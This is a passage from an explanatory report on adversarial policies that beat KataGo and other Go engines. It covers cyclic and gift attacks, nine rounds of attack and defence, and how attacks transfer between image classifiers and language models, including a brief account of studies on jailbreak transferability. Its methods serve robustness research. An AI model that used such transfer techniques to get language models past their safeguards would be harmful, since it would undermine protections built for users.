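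DeepNash, the other suggestion, learned to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger game tree than Go's. Its learning rule moves play towards an equilibrium instead of cycling through strategies that each beat only the one before. But DeepNash still learns by self-play. If a Go engine overlooks the danger to a ring of stones because neither copy ever tries to capture one, changing the learning rule may not fix the problem.

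Tseng and colleagues list both methods as future work and cite no test of either in Go. The idea that more varied opponents would remove the flaw is reasonable but has no direct experimental support in Go yet.

### KataGo's own transformer networks

KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the new networks, released in 2026, give much stronger analysis at essentially the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. In the 2024 experiment, the transformer was weaker than convolutional networks for the same computation. The improvement suggests that the earlier engine did not show how well transformers can play Go.

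Fewer misreadings in complicated fights would be encouraging, but ordinary fights don't test how well the new networks handle rings of stones. AI Sensei mentions no games against a cyclic adversary, and there appears to be no published test of the new networks against one.

KataGo now trains on ring positions, so if a transformer resisted the attack, the reason might be its training rather than its design. A fairer test would train a convolutional network and a transformer to similar strength on the same KataGo games, then train a new adversary against each using the same amount of computation.

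## Transfer between versions of one engine

KataGo's successive networks are the most closely related networks on which anyone has tried a cyclic attack. They run in the same program and are trained on one growing collection of self-play games. Their architecture varies (40 blocks of layers in the 2022 network, 60 in a larger series, 18 of a newer type from 2023), but they are far more similar to each other than to Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. They differ mainly in how long they have trained and, since December 2022, in whether that training included cyclic positions.

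### Early, middle and late networks

Wang and colleagues tested saved versions of their adversary against three KataGo networks playing without search: a very early network, one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the 2022 network. The adversary soon learned to beat the early network, but these attacks did not transfer well to the other two. After about 220 million training steps, it won consistently against both the middle network and the 2022 network. At the same time, its win rate against the early network began to fall, though never to zero.

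The adversary's curriculum had started with that early network, so the adversary was losing to an opponent it had already learned to beat. The early network probably evaluated its groups no more accurately than stronger networks do, but the needless defensive moves described earlier seem to have saved it. Stronger networks have learned not to waste moves, so they skip these defenses and are vulnerable to the attack.

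The result for the middle network is not clean evidence of zero-shot transfer, because the adversary trained against a series of successive networks that may have included this one or a close neighbour. A cleaner test uses a 60-block network from December 2022, the last that KataGo's developers released before they began training against rings. The adversary had never trained against this network, yet it won all 50 games against it at 200 visits, so the true win rate is very likely above 92%. The attack therefore transferred almost perfectly to a newer and larger KataGo network. Leela Zero lost only 6.1% of its games, but it used up to 40,000 visits, so the two results are not fully comparable.

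### KataGo's training against rings

In mid-December 2022, KataGo began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. David Wu picked these positions by hand from the adversary's games. He also spent several hours adding contrasting examples, in which the same ring of stones had a different number of liberties or of eyes that only looked false. As players online found other kinds of ring, KataGo's developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The remaining games were ordinary self-play, to preserve KataGo's general strength.

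Progress was uneven in the first months of this training. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one participant posted test positions and charts of how successive networks evaluated them. In one group, the ring is alive, so KataGo's estimated chance of winning should be above 90%, but the estimates were scattered, and many had dropped sharply partway through the training. The participant thought that the training had made the network too likely to evaluate rings as dead, including some that were safe. The network's choice of moves improved sooner than its estimates.

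Many of the estimates rose and fell together, so the network was learning something general about ring-shaped groups. But the overshoot suggests that its overall evaluation of them changed before it could distinguish live groups from dead ones.

The training did stop the original adversary. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the paper's website, reports that by May 2023 KataGo beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search. Networks with 18, 40 and 60 blocks train on the same games, and all became resistant at about the same rate for a given amount of data. Both the attack and the defence had now transferred between network sizes, but a small change in the training games was enough to stop the attack.

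### Fine-tuned attacks on the defended networks

The researchers then attacked three of the defended networks in turn. For the May 2023 network, they trained the original adversary further, and they used the resulting attack as the starting point for attacking the other two.

| KataGo network | Extra training for the attack | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
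| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The 17.5% comes from only 40 games, so the true rate could be from about 7% to 33%. Training the three attacks, including all earlier stages, took 9% to 13% as much computation as training the networks they beat.

All three attacks capture a ring, but in different ways. The first moved the ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side. The attack on the December 2023 network builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training left fewer kinds of ring that still fooled it, so the adversary had to be more exact.

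KataGo's developers added positions from this attack to the training in February 2024. By May, the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. This defence took effect much faster than the first one, which had needed several hundred million training steps. The researchers then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won most of its games against the May 2024 network.

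A few hand-picked positions cannot cover all the kinds of ring that Wu described in the discussion under *Beyond the Board*. Even ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the ring has an eye or whether the group inside is alive, would give 1,024 combinations.

The attack made for the May 2024 network also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The attack trained specifically for the December 2023 network won 27%, after almost four times as much extra training. The table is therefore misleading if read as showing that later versions of KataGo take less training to exploit. Tseng and colleagues guess that the earlier attack had a needlessly long curriculum and happened to settle on a narrow variant that was hard to improve.

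The compute needed for the next attack is hard to forecast. Wang and colleagues estimated very roughly, from the trend in their first fine-tuning run, that a win rate above 90% against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 GPU-days. After 293 GPU-days of extra training, a later attack reached a 75% win rate against a stronger network. The networks and win rates differ, so the estimate may still be right for the May 2023 network, but it would have been a poor guide to the compute needed to attack KataGo's later versions.

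### Attacks tried on other versions

The researchers also tried several of these attacks on versions of KataGo other than their latest target.

| Latest target in training | Version it was tried on | Search | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | December 2022, not yet trained on rings | 200 visits | 100% |
| 2022 | May 2023 | none | 5.9% |
| May 2023, 60 blocks | 18-block network from about the same time | 4,096 visits | 12.8% |
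| May 2023 | 2022 | 4,096 visits | 55.8% |
| December 2023 | May 2024 | 4,096 visits | 3% |
| May 2024 | December 2023 | 65,536 visits | 35% |

Attacks work better on older versions of an engine, which have not trained against them, than on newer versions that have. But adapting an attack to a newer version can weaken it against an older one. Fine-tuning the original adversary against the May 2023 network cut its win rate against the 2022 network from 97.3% to 55.8%.

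The third row shows that an attack does not always transfer well between networks of different sizes. The 18-block and 60-block networks were trained on the same games, including games with rings, yet the attack did much worse on the network it had not trained against (12.8% compared with 47%). Before the defence, going from 40 to 60 blocks had made no visible difference. One possible reason is that a network that misjudges nearly all rings can easily be beaten with any of them, whereas the few mistakes left after training on rings depend more on the individual network.

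### The gift attack

Training against rings left a weakness that does not involve them. Tseng and colleagues took a version of the adversary from before it had settled on rings and trained it against the December 2023 network for another 1,697 GPU-days. The adversary then won 91% of its games at 512 visits. Its entire training used about 6% as much computation as the network's.

In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and so revives a dead enemy group. KataGo cannot recapture a stone because of the superko rule, a broader form of the ko rule that forbids recreating any earlier whole-board position.

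*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. At move 263, the adversary made one eye for a large group at the top of the board, but the group needed a second eye to live. KataGo offered two stones there at move 344. The adversary captured them, KataGo could not recapture, and the group had its second eye by move 347. KataGo made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

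KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves the superko rule forbids, so it could in principle have detected the problem. But Wu found that its raw outputs in these positions did not change when the version of the superko rule changed. The rule almost never affects who wins, and the same shape often occurs harmlessly in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order. Wu's best guess is that the network had generalised too far from the harmless cases. If so, the cause is similar to that of the cyclic attack, since KataGo relies on a shortcut that is right in nearly every self-play game.

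The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring. The attack becomes much weaker as KataGo searches more. After the developers also added positions from this attack to the training data, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

The attack also transferred poorly to KataGo's older 18-block networks, even though Wu found that they misjudge the same positions as recent networks do. This suggests that the adversary had learned to set up those positions only against recent networks.

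### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues had no control over the defence of KataGo's official networks, so they also trained a victim and an adversary against each other, a process they call iterated adversarial training. They started with the 2022 KataGo network as the victim, $v_0$, and the original cyclic adversary, $a_0$. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then froze the victim and trained the adversary against it.

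The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. That is a far larger share of attack games than in KataGo's official training. They were also complete games instead of hand-picked positions, so the method doesn't require a Go expert to choose examples.

The researchers then played the adversaries from all rounds against the victims from all rounds. If $w(a_i, v_j)$ is the win rate of the adversary from round $i$ against the victim from round $j$, the results mostly follow a simple pattern when the victim uses at least 16 visits:

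$$w(a_i, v_j)\ \text{is}\ \begin{cases}\text{high} & \text{if } i \ge j\\ \text{low} & \text{if } i < j\end{cases}$$

Each adversary beats the victim it trained against and all earlier victims, and each victim beats all the adversaries from earlier rounds. With very little search, however, the victims are still vulnerable to the old attacks. Even with more search they rarely win every game, although the adversaries play very weak Go.

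The victim's training data still included games from all earlier rounds, so it could keep training against old attacks. The adversary's data from each round had dropped out by the end of the next, yet the adversary still beat the older victims. The researchers take this as a sign that newer attacks transfer well to older victims. The transfer is not strictly zero-shot, because each adversary descends from earlier ones that trained against those victims.

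All nine adversaries used a ring, but the group inside it kept changing. It was small and alive in the first round and very large in the second. In the seventh and eighth it contained kos, and in the last it was a small diamond. The victim had to learn each variant separately, whereas people find them about equally easy to defend against because they can capture the inner group in time.

Training a victim to resist a known attack took far less compute than training an adversary. In the first round, the victim's win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, whereas the original adversary had taken 2,223 to train. In the fourth, the victim trained for 8 GPU-days and the next adversary for 1,195. Adversary training was therefore the main limit on how many rounds the researchers could run.

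The defence somewhat reduced playing strength. With 4,096 visits per side, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final victim, a gap of about 115 Elo points. KataGo's much smaller share of ring positions was meant to avoid such a reduction.

The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 are exceptions to the pattern, because they did badly even against the victims they had trained against once those victims used 16 visits or more. If the contest had ended after the eighth round, the defence might have seemed to have finally worked. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer than most, then beat every victim at 4,096 visits, including the three that the weak adversaries had trained against. Those three weak adversaries had probably become stuck on poor variants of the attack.

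### Three attacks on the final victim

No victim trained against the ninth adversary, so its results measure how well the final defence works. It won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including all earlier rounds, used 26% as much computation as the victim's.

The researchers had trained that adversary against each round of the defence in turn. They then trained a separate adversary against only the final victim, to imitate an attacker who has access only to the finished engine. They started from the same early adversary that had led to the gift attack. That early version did not yet specialise in rings, but the new adversary still developed its own ring attack.

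This adversary leads the victim to hold its ring together with "bamboo joints", in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. These are normally very secure, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner can connect on the other. The adversary surrounds the ring, leaves many of its own stones open to capture, and then threatens to cut one of the joints. The victim makes the usual connecting move, which fills a liberty that the ring needed, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

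*Iterated adversarial training* gives this adversary's win rate as 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The adversary had used about 5% as much computation as its victim. Tseng and colleagues also trained a third adversary, starting from the finished original one. This third adversary, which begins its games by passing several times, won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

Adversarial training and 4,096 visits together do not make KataGo safe, although the last two attacks alone might suggest it. The ninth adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Like those two attacks, it had never trained against more than 512 visits, so the amount of search in training does not explain why it did better. Tseng and colleagues suggest that total training, the starting network and chance all matter, but none of their explanations fits every attack.

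A low win rate is weak evidence that an engine is safe. An old attack can fail on a new version because the network now evaluates rings correctly, because it has learned to counter only that variant, or because it happens to play a move that spoils the trap. KataGo's history includes clear examples of the second and third causes but none of the first. A high win rate is much more informative, because a weak player could hardly win so often unless the new version had the flaw. The low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are likewise weak evidence that those engines are safe.

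### KataGo's networks since May 2024

The published tests stop with the May 2024 network. That month, the KataGo project also released the first of its larger, 28-block networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these, because they would have had to merge a newer version of KataGo into their own software first. There appears to be no published match between a trained adversary and any KataGo network released since.

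KataGo's networks have changed considerably. According to the log on its training site, the contributor hzy and the company ZhiziGo released two strong networks in March and April 2026. The April network, with 40 large blocks, became the strongest with a reliable rating, and the project began using it for self-play. KataGo has also adopted transformer networks, as AI Sensei announced.

KataGo's training against known weaknesses has also continued. Its *Extra Networks* page, which covers networks outside the main series, mentions ongoing work through 2025 on blind spots and misjudged positions but does not specify whether this includes rings. It also describes a privately fine-tuned network from late 2024 that is about as strong as the official ones in normal games but may lack the latest of these corrections. Two versions of KataGo can therefore have nearly the same rating but resist different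 attacks.

The March 2026 network trained mostly on KataGo's public training data, so its training probably included many rings. The April network also trained on data supplied by its makers. Both probably resist the original adversary, as KataGo's official networks have since 2023. They may well lose to a new variant, since every defended network the researchers attacked did, but nobody has measured how much computation beating them would take.

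Running the old adversaries against the 2026 networks would take little compute, but if they lost repeatedly, that would not show that the networks are robust. Training an adversary against the new network itself would be a better test. For the May 2024 network, 293 GPU-days of extra training were enough to produce a successful adversary. A larger network would require more GPU time because each of its moves takes more computation.

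## What determines transfer between image models and between language models

Researchers have measured transfer for only a handful of pairs of Go engines, and each measurement takes many whole games. They have far more evidence from image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" or "car" to a picture, because each test takes a fraction of a second. Researchers have run these tests since 2013 and later extended them to language models. Some of their explanations for transfer also apply to Go, but others depend on properties of images that Go positions lack.

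### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. In one set of photographs, barely visible changes made the network label every picture an ostrich.

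They then tested images made to fool one network on other networks. On handwritten digits, images that always fooled a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time. Random noise about one and a half times as strong never fooled the smaller network, and noise more than four times as strong fooled it only 5% of the time, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. Across all pairs of models in this experiment, transfer rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%. Some images even fooled networks trained on entirely different examples, which suggested that the weakness did not come from one network's training set.

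Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an early explanation of transfer in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks behave almost linearly, which means that tiny changes to many parts of an input add up to a large change in the output if they all push it the same way. Suppose a linear classifier of 784-pixel digits gives every pixel a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each pixel by 0.05 of its range, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92, although no single pixel looks much different. If another model has learned similar weights for the same task, the same change will raise its score too.

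### The gradient condition

The loss measures how wrong a model's output is for a given picture. Its gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel increases, and so points in the direction of the steepest rise. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the source model and the target model at a picture $x$. For a small change $\delta$, the target's loss is approximately

$$\ell_T(x+\delta) \approx \ell_T(x) + \delta^{\top} g_T$$

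An attacker who knows only the source takes a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the source's gradient, $\delta = \varepsilon\, g_S/\lVert g_S\rVert$. Substituting this step gives the rise in the target's loss:

$$\Delta\ell_T \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{g_S^{\top} g_T}{\lVert g_S\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g_T\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the source's gradient drops out because the attacker fixes the length of the step.

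In a two-pixel picture, suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the attacker's step has length 0.1. An attacker who knew the target would step by (0.06, 0.08) and raise its loss by 0.5. If the source's gradient is (2, 0), the step is (0.1, 0) and the target's loss rises by 0.3. The formula gives the same result, since the cosine between the gradients is 0.6 and 0.1 × 5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A source gradient of (4, −3) is at right angles to the target's, so the attack doesn't change the target's loss. With a source gradient of (−2, 0), the attack lowers the target's loss by 0.3.

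Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this condition and tested both of its factors, the length of the target's gradient and the alignment of the two gradients. They added the variability of the source's loss, which is its variance when the source trains on different samples of the same data:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell_S(x)^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell_S(x)\bigr]^2$$

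When a source model has high variability, the locations of the peaks in its loss depend on the particular sample it was trained on. An attack that reaches one of these peaks may not transfer, because the target's loss may not have a peak at the same input.

Their first test used handwritten 8s and 9s and six kinds of classifier, including linear models, small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). They trained a simple, smooth version and a more complex version of each kind, using separate sets of 5,900 digits for the source and target models. For each kind that has gradients, the complex version had larger gradients and was easier to fool directly. Attacks built on simple sources transferred better on average, even when those sources were trained on only a fifth of the data. The cosine between two models' gradients also predicted how much of a direct attack's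 effect would remain after transfer.

Gradient lengths can be compared only between models of the same kind. One logistic classifier had the longest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. A target can be vulnerable without having gradients. Random forests have none, yet small changes fooled them because their trees often split on tiny differences. One tree separated 8s from 9s by whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

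### Shared directions and shared boundaries

Large networks fit the formula less well. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Between 61% and 95% of the images made to fool one network also fooled another, even though the networks' gradients were almost at right angles, which means small steps should hardly transfer.

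The size of the changes explains part of this. On a scale from 0 to 255, a typical change of less than 2 per pixel was enough to fool the source model, but these images transferred poorly. Those that transferred well had typical changes of about 23. If the loss were linear and the gradients equally long, a change more than eleven times as large would make up for a cosine of only 0.09. But the formula describes only small steps, because the loss is not linear over larger distances.

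Liu and colleagues mapped where each of five networks stops labeling a picture correctly as the picture changes. In the plane they plotted, the five boundaries nearly coincided. However, one network also gave wrong labels in a small area inside the region where the others were correct, so an attack that ends there fools only that network.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many independent directions of attack two models share. Their method looks for directions at right angles to each other that all raise the loss enough to cause an error. If each must have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient, the largest possible number is

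$$k = \min\{\lfloor 1/\alpha^2 \rfloor,\ d\}$$

for a picture with $d$ pixels, because the squares of the cosines cannot add up to more than one. A cosine of 0.15, for instance, leaves room for 44 directions.

In tests on two fully connected networks trained on digits, about 44 directions of change per image fooled the source network, and about 25 of those also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. For two convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the source and only two transferred. The total change to each image had length 5. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, this is 18% of the full range per pixel, which is easy to see.

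Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the decision boundaries of two networks. In the direction of the attack, the source network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the source's. Training the second network on adversarial images widened this gap to 0.63. A change of length 5 still easily covers both distances, so this training did not stop transferred attacks.

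They also constructed a case in which transfer fails even though both models are accurate and easy to fool. A linear and a quadratic model learned to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. The researchers then added two pixels to every image, with the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. A linear model cannot use this clue, but a quadratic one can, because the product of the two pixels is positive for 7s and negative for 3s. Flipping the sign of one pixel reverses the sign of the product, so this tiny change fooled the quadratic model but not the linear one. Ordinary attacks on the linear model no longer fooled the quadratic one.

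### Predictive but fragile features

Why would separately trained models share directions of attack at all? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace them to the data. They define a feature as a number $f(x)$ computed from the picture, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

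$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst change in a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A feature that meets only the first condition is predictive but fragile. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive feature, fragile or not. Two networks trained on similar data will therefore learn many of the same fragile features, and an attack that reverses those features will fool both.

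The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether adversarial changes contain predictive information. The researchers slightly changed a photograph of, say, a dog until a standard network labelled it "cat", then stored it under that label. They built a whole training set this way, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

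A little visible information about the new class might have leaked into the altered pictures. The researchers therefore ran a harder version in which the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. A network that relied on visible features would mislabel almost every ordinary photograph. The new network still got 43.7% right, so the fragile features must have carried real information about the classes.

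To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures, which they had made with one source network. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also, when trained normally, the ones fooled most often by the source network's adversarial images. This is only a correlation across five designs, but it is what we would expect if transfer came from features the networks share. They accept that adversarial images can have other causes, and cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial changes that do not transfer and found that a network cannot learn to classify well from them.

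*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found limits to this explanation. Fragile features were much less useful to models trained under a different paradigm, and adversarial examples transferred poorly between paradigms. The features may therefore depend on both the data and how a model learns from it.

Training a model to resist attacks also affects how well attacks transfer between it and other models. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that attacks built on resistant source models transferred better, and suggested that robust features are more universal. But in tests with nine attacks and 181 models, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) found that attacks worked best when source and target were either both defended or both undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10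 models, undefended sources reduced accuracy by 49.2 percentage points more than the most effective defended source. Against defended models, even the least effective defended source reduced accuracy by 4.6 points more than the undefended ones.

### Any error or a particular error

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce one that the attacker chose. Let $z_j$ be the model's score for label $j$ on the altered picture, $y$ the correct label and $t$ the chosen one. The conditions for success are

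$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{j\neq y} z_j > z_y \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } z_t > \max_{j\neq t} z_j$$

If a classifier has 1,000 labels, an untargeted attack succeeds when any of the 999 wrong labels scores higher than the correct one, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the attacker's chosen label scores higher than all 999 others.

Liu and colleagues tested both on 100 photographs. For the rows below with four sources, they built each attack on four of their five networks and tested it on the fifth.

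| Attack | Source networks | Typical change per pixel (of 255) | Success on a network not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 1 | 23 to 24 | 61% to 95% |
| Any wrong label | 4 | 17 to 18 | 94% to 100% |
| Chosen wrong label | 1 | 23 to 24 | 0% to 4% |
| Chosen wrong label | 4 | 30 to 31 | 11% to 46% |

Their maps of the networks' answers suggest why. The boundary of the correct label is fairly similar across networks, but the labels beyond it vary more. For a picture of an anemone fish, three closely related networks all switched first to "orange", but even these gave different labels further out. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels in the mapped plane, so an attacker could not reach most target labels by changing the picture in those directions.

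Using several source models helps an attack transfer because an attack that works on all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. Liu and colleagues also tested their targeted images on Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and models they did not know. Images built on one network misled Clarifai 57% of the time but produced a label close to the target only 2% of the time. With four networks, these figures rose to 76% and 18%. *BlackboxBench* (2023) still found targeted transfer harder than untargeted transfer in a broad comparison, but the gap was much smaller for methods that first adjust the source model.

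### Similar representations inside the models

Work from 2025 and 2026 looks inside the models for what they share. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the observation that a network often represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions. It must then store them in directions that overlap. If the internal state is $\mathbf{h} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ its direction, of length one, then reading off concept $j$ gives

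$$\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i$$

Concepts whose directions overlap interfere with each other. If two directions overlap by 0.3, a concept at strength 1 makes the other appear at strength 0.3. The total interference stays small in ordinary pictures because few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can combine many small overlaps that all favour the same wrong answer.

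Correlations in the training data influence which concepts overlap, so models trained on similar data can develop similar arrangements of concepts. In an artificial task that let the researchers control this, attack transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements became more alike. The researchers found signs of the same mechanism in attacks on image classifiers, but regard it as one sufficient cause of vulnerability among several.

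For language models, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 models from three families. They studied jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards. To measure similarity, they gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 other prompts each model represented as closest to each one. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of such links in two models, their similarity is the share of links they have in common:

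$$m = \frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

Among the 380 pairs, no pair with high similarity showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similar representations therefore seem to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer. Making two models more similar also made jailbreaks transfer better between them, which is evidence that similarity helps cause transfer.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains how models can share weaknesses despite different internals. Suppose one model computes $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, and another transforms the same information, with internal values $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^{\top}w$. The transformation cancels out, so both models give the same answer to every input, and any attack on the input works equally well on both. But an attack that adds $\delta$ directly to the internal values changes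 the first model's answer by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best attack on the first model has on average about 3.5% as large an effect on the second, and half the time it pushes the answer in the wrong direction.

Experiments gave the same result. Among ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, attacks on the pictures transferred with little loss, while attacks on the classifiers' internal values mostly failed. This may also explain why, in two earlier studies, adversarial images that got one vision-language model past its safeguards did not work on others. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such a model converts a picture into internal values for its language part, so changing the picture resembles changing those values. Attacks through text did transfer, though success on individual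 models ranged from 0% to 100%. Image attacks also transferred when the models' internal representations matched closely.

### Mistakes that language models share

Language models also often make the same mistakes without an attack. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. The average was 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

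Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a misleading question or a mistake in the answer key would produce shared errors among good models. The result still suggests that models' errors do not automatically become more independent as the models improve.

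Later studies of narrower tasks also found that language models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while errors of human forecasters usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

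An attacker can look for shared mistakes of this kind, but an attack based on them may not transfer, because the attacker must still find an input that triggers the mistake in a model they cannot test.

### Which factors carry over to Go

A single ring position closely resembles an adversarial image. In the paired boards described earlier, changing or moving a stone or two left the true result the same but sharply changed KataGo's evaluation. Such positions also transfer well. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misjudged rings that Wu set up by hand, and the original cyclic adversary won most of its games against an unfamiliar convolutional network when a ring was already on the board. Image attacks also give the target a finished input. Games from an empty board are a much harder test, so comparing the adversary's low win rates in those games directly with transfer rates for images would make Go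 engines look more different from each other than they are.

Shared features are a plausible explanation for the transfer between Go engines. A rule such as adding up liberties along a group is predictive because it works in nearly every training game, but fragile because it fails when the group forms a loop. Engines trained on similar games may therefore learn the same rule. This differs from the case Ilyas and colleagues describe, in which fragile features appear throughout the training pictures and a network that ignored them would lose accuracy. Large loops hardly ever appear in training games, so an engine could in principle learn to judge them correctly with almost no loss of strength in ordinary play. In practice, adversarial training did make one network somewhat weaker.

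People can also see a ring and explain what is wrong with the engine's judgement, which they cannot do with the noise in an adversarial image. If models are more likely to share features that people recognise, as *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* suggests for images, this may help explain why Pelrine's version of the attack worked on several engines. The flaw also appears both in networks that learned from human games and in networks that learned by self-play.

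Gradient alignment does not apply directly to Go because each point on the board is empty, black or white, so an attacker cannot make arbitrarily small changes. That restriction alone may not matter much. Demontis and colleagues also attacked Android malware detectors whose inputs were lists of yes-or-no properties, allowing the attacker only to add properties, and alignment still predicted transfer. For Go, one could change one stone at a time, record how much each change moves an engine's evaluation, and compare the results for two engines. But a single stone often changes who is winning, whereas a slight change to a picture of a dog leaves it a dog. A strong reaction to one stone may therefore be correct, so the size of these evaluation changes is a poor measure of how vulnerable an engine is.

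The bigger obstacle is that the attack lasts for hundreds of moves and the target replies to each one. Let $A_S(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the probability that an adversary trained on engine $S$ plays move $a_t$ in position $s_t$, and $T(b_t \mid s_t, a_t)$ the probability that the target answers with $b_t$. The probability of a particular game is then

$$P = \prod_{t} A_S(a_t \mid s_t)\;T(b_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

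A new target engine affects the course of the game with every move, so an adversary overfitted to KataGo can fail to build the ring of stones it was aiming for, even if both engines would misjudge that ring. Attacks on image classifiers don't have this problem, because the target classifies the image only after the attacker has finished changing it.

The cyclic attack is more like a targeted attack than an untargeted one, because it depends on the victim making one particular kind of blunder, even though any losing blunder would be enough to win. For image models, building targeted attacks on several different source models greatly improved transfer. A Go adversary trained against KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo together might also transfer better, because it could rely less on behavior specific to KataGo. No published experiment appears to have tested this. The original adversary's curriculum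 included successive versions of KataGo, but these are probably too closely related to have the same effect. Measuring zero-shot transfer would require games against another engine that was not used in training.

Attacks on KataGo also partly follow the pattern Fenaux and colleagues found, in which attacks transfer better when source and target match. Fine-tuning the original adversary against a defended network made it much weaker against the undefended 2022 network, but later adversaries in the nine rounds of attack and defence mostly still beat earlier victims.

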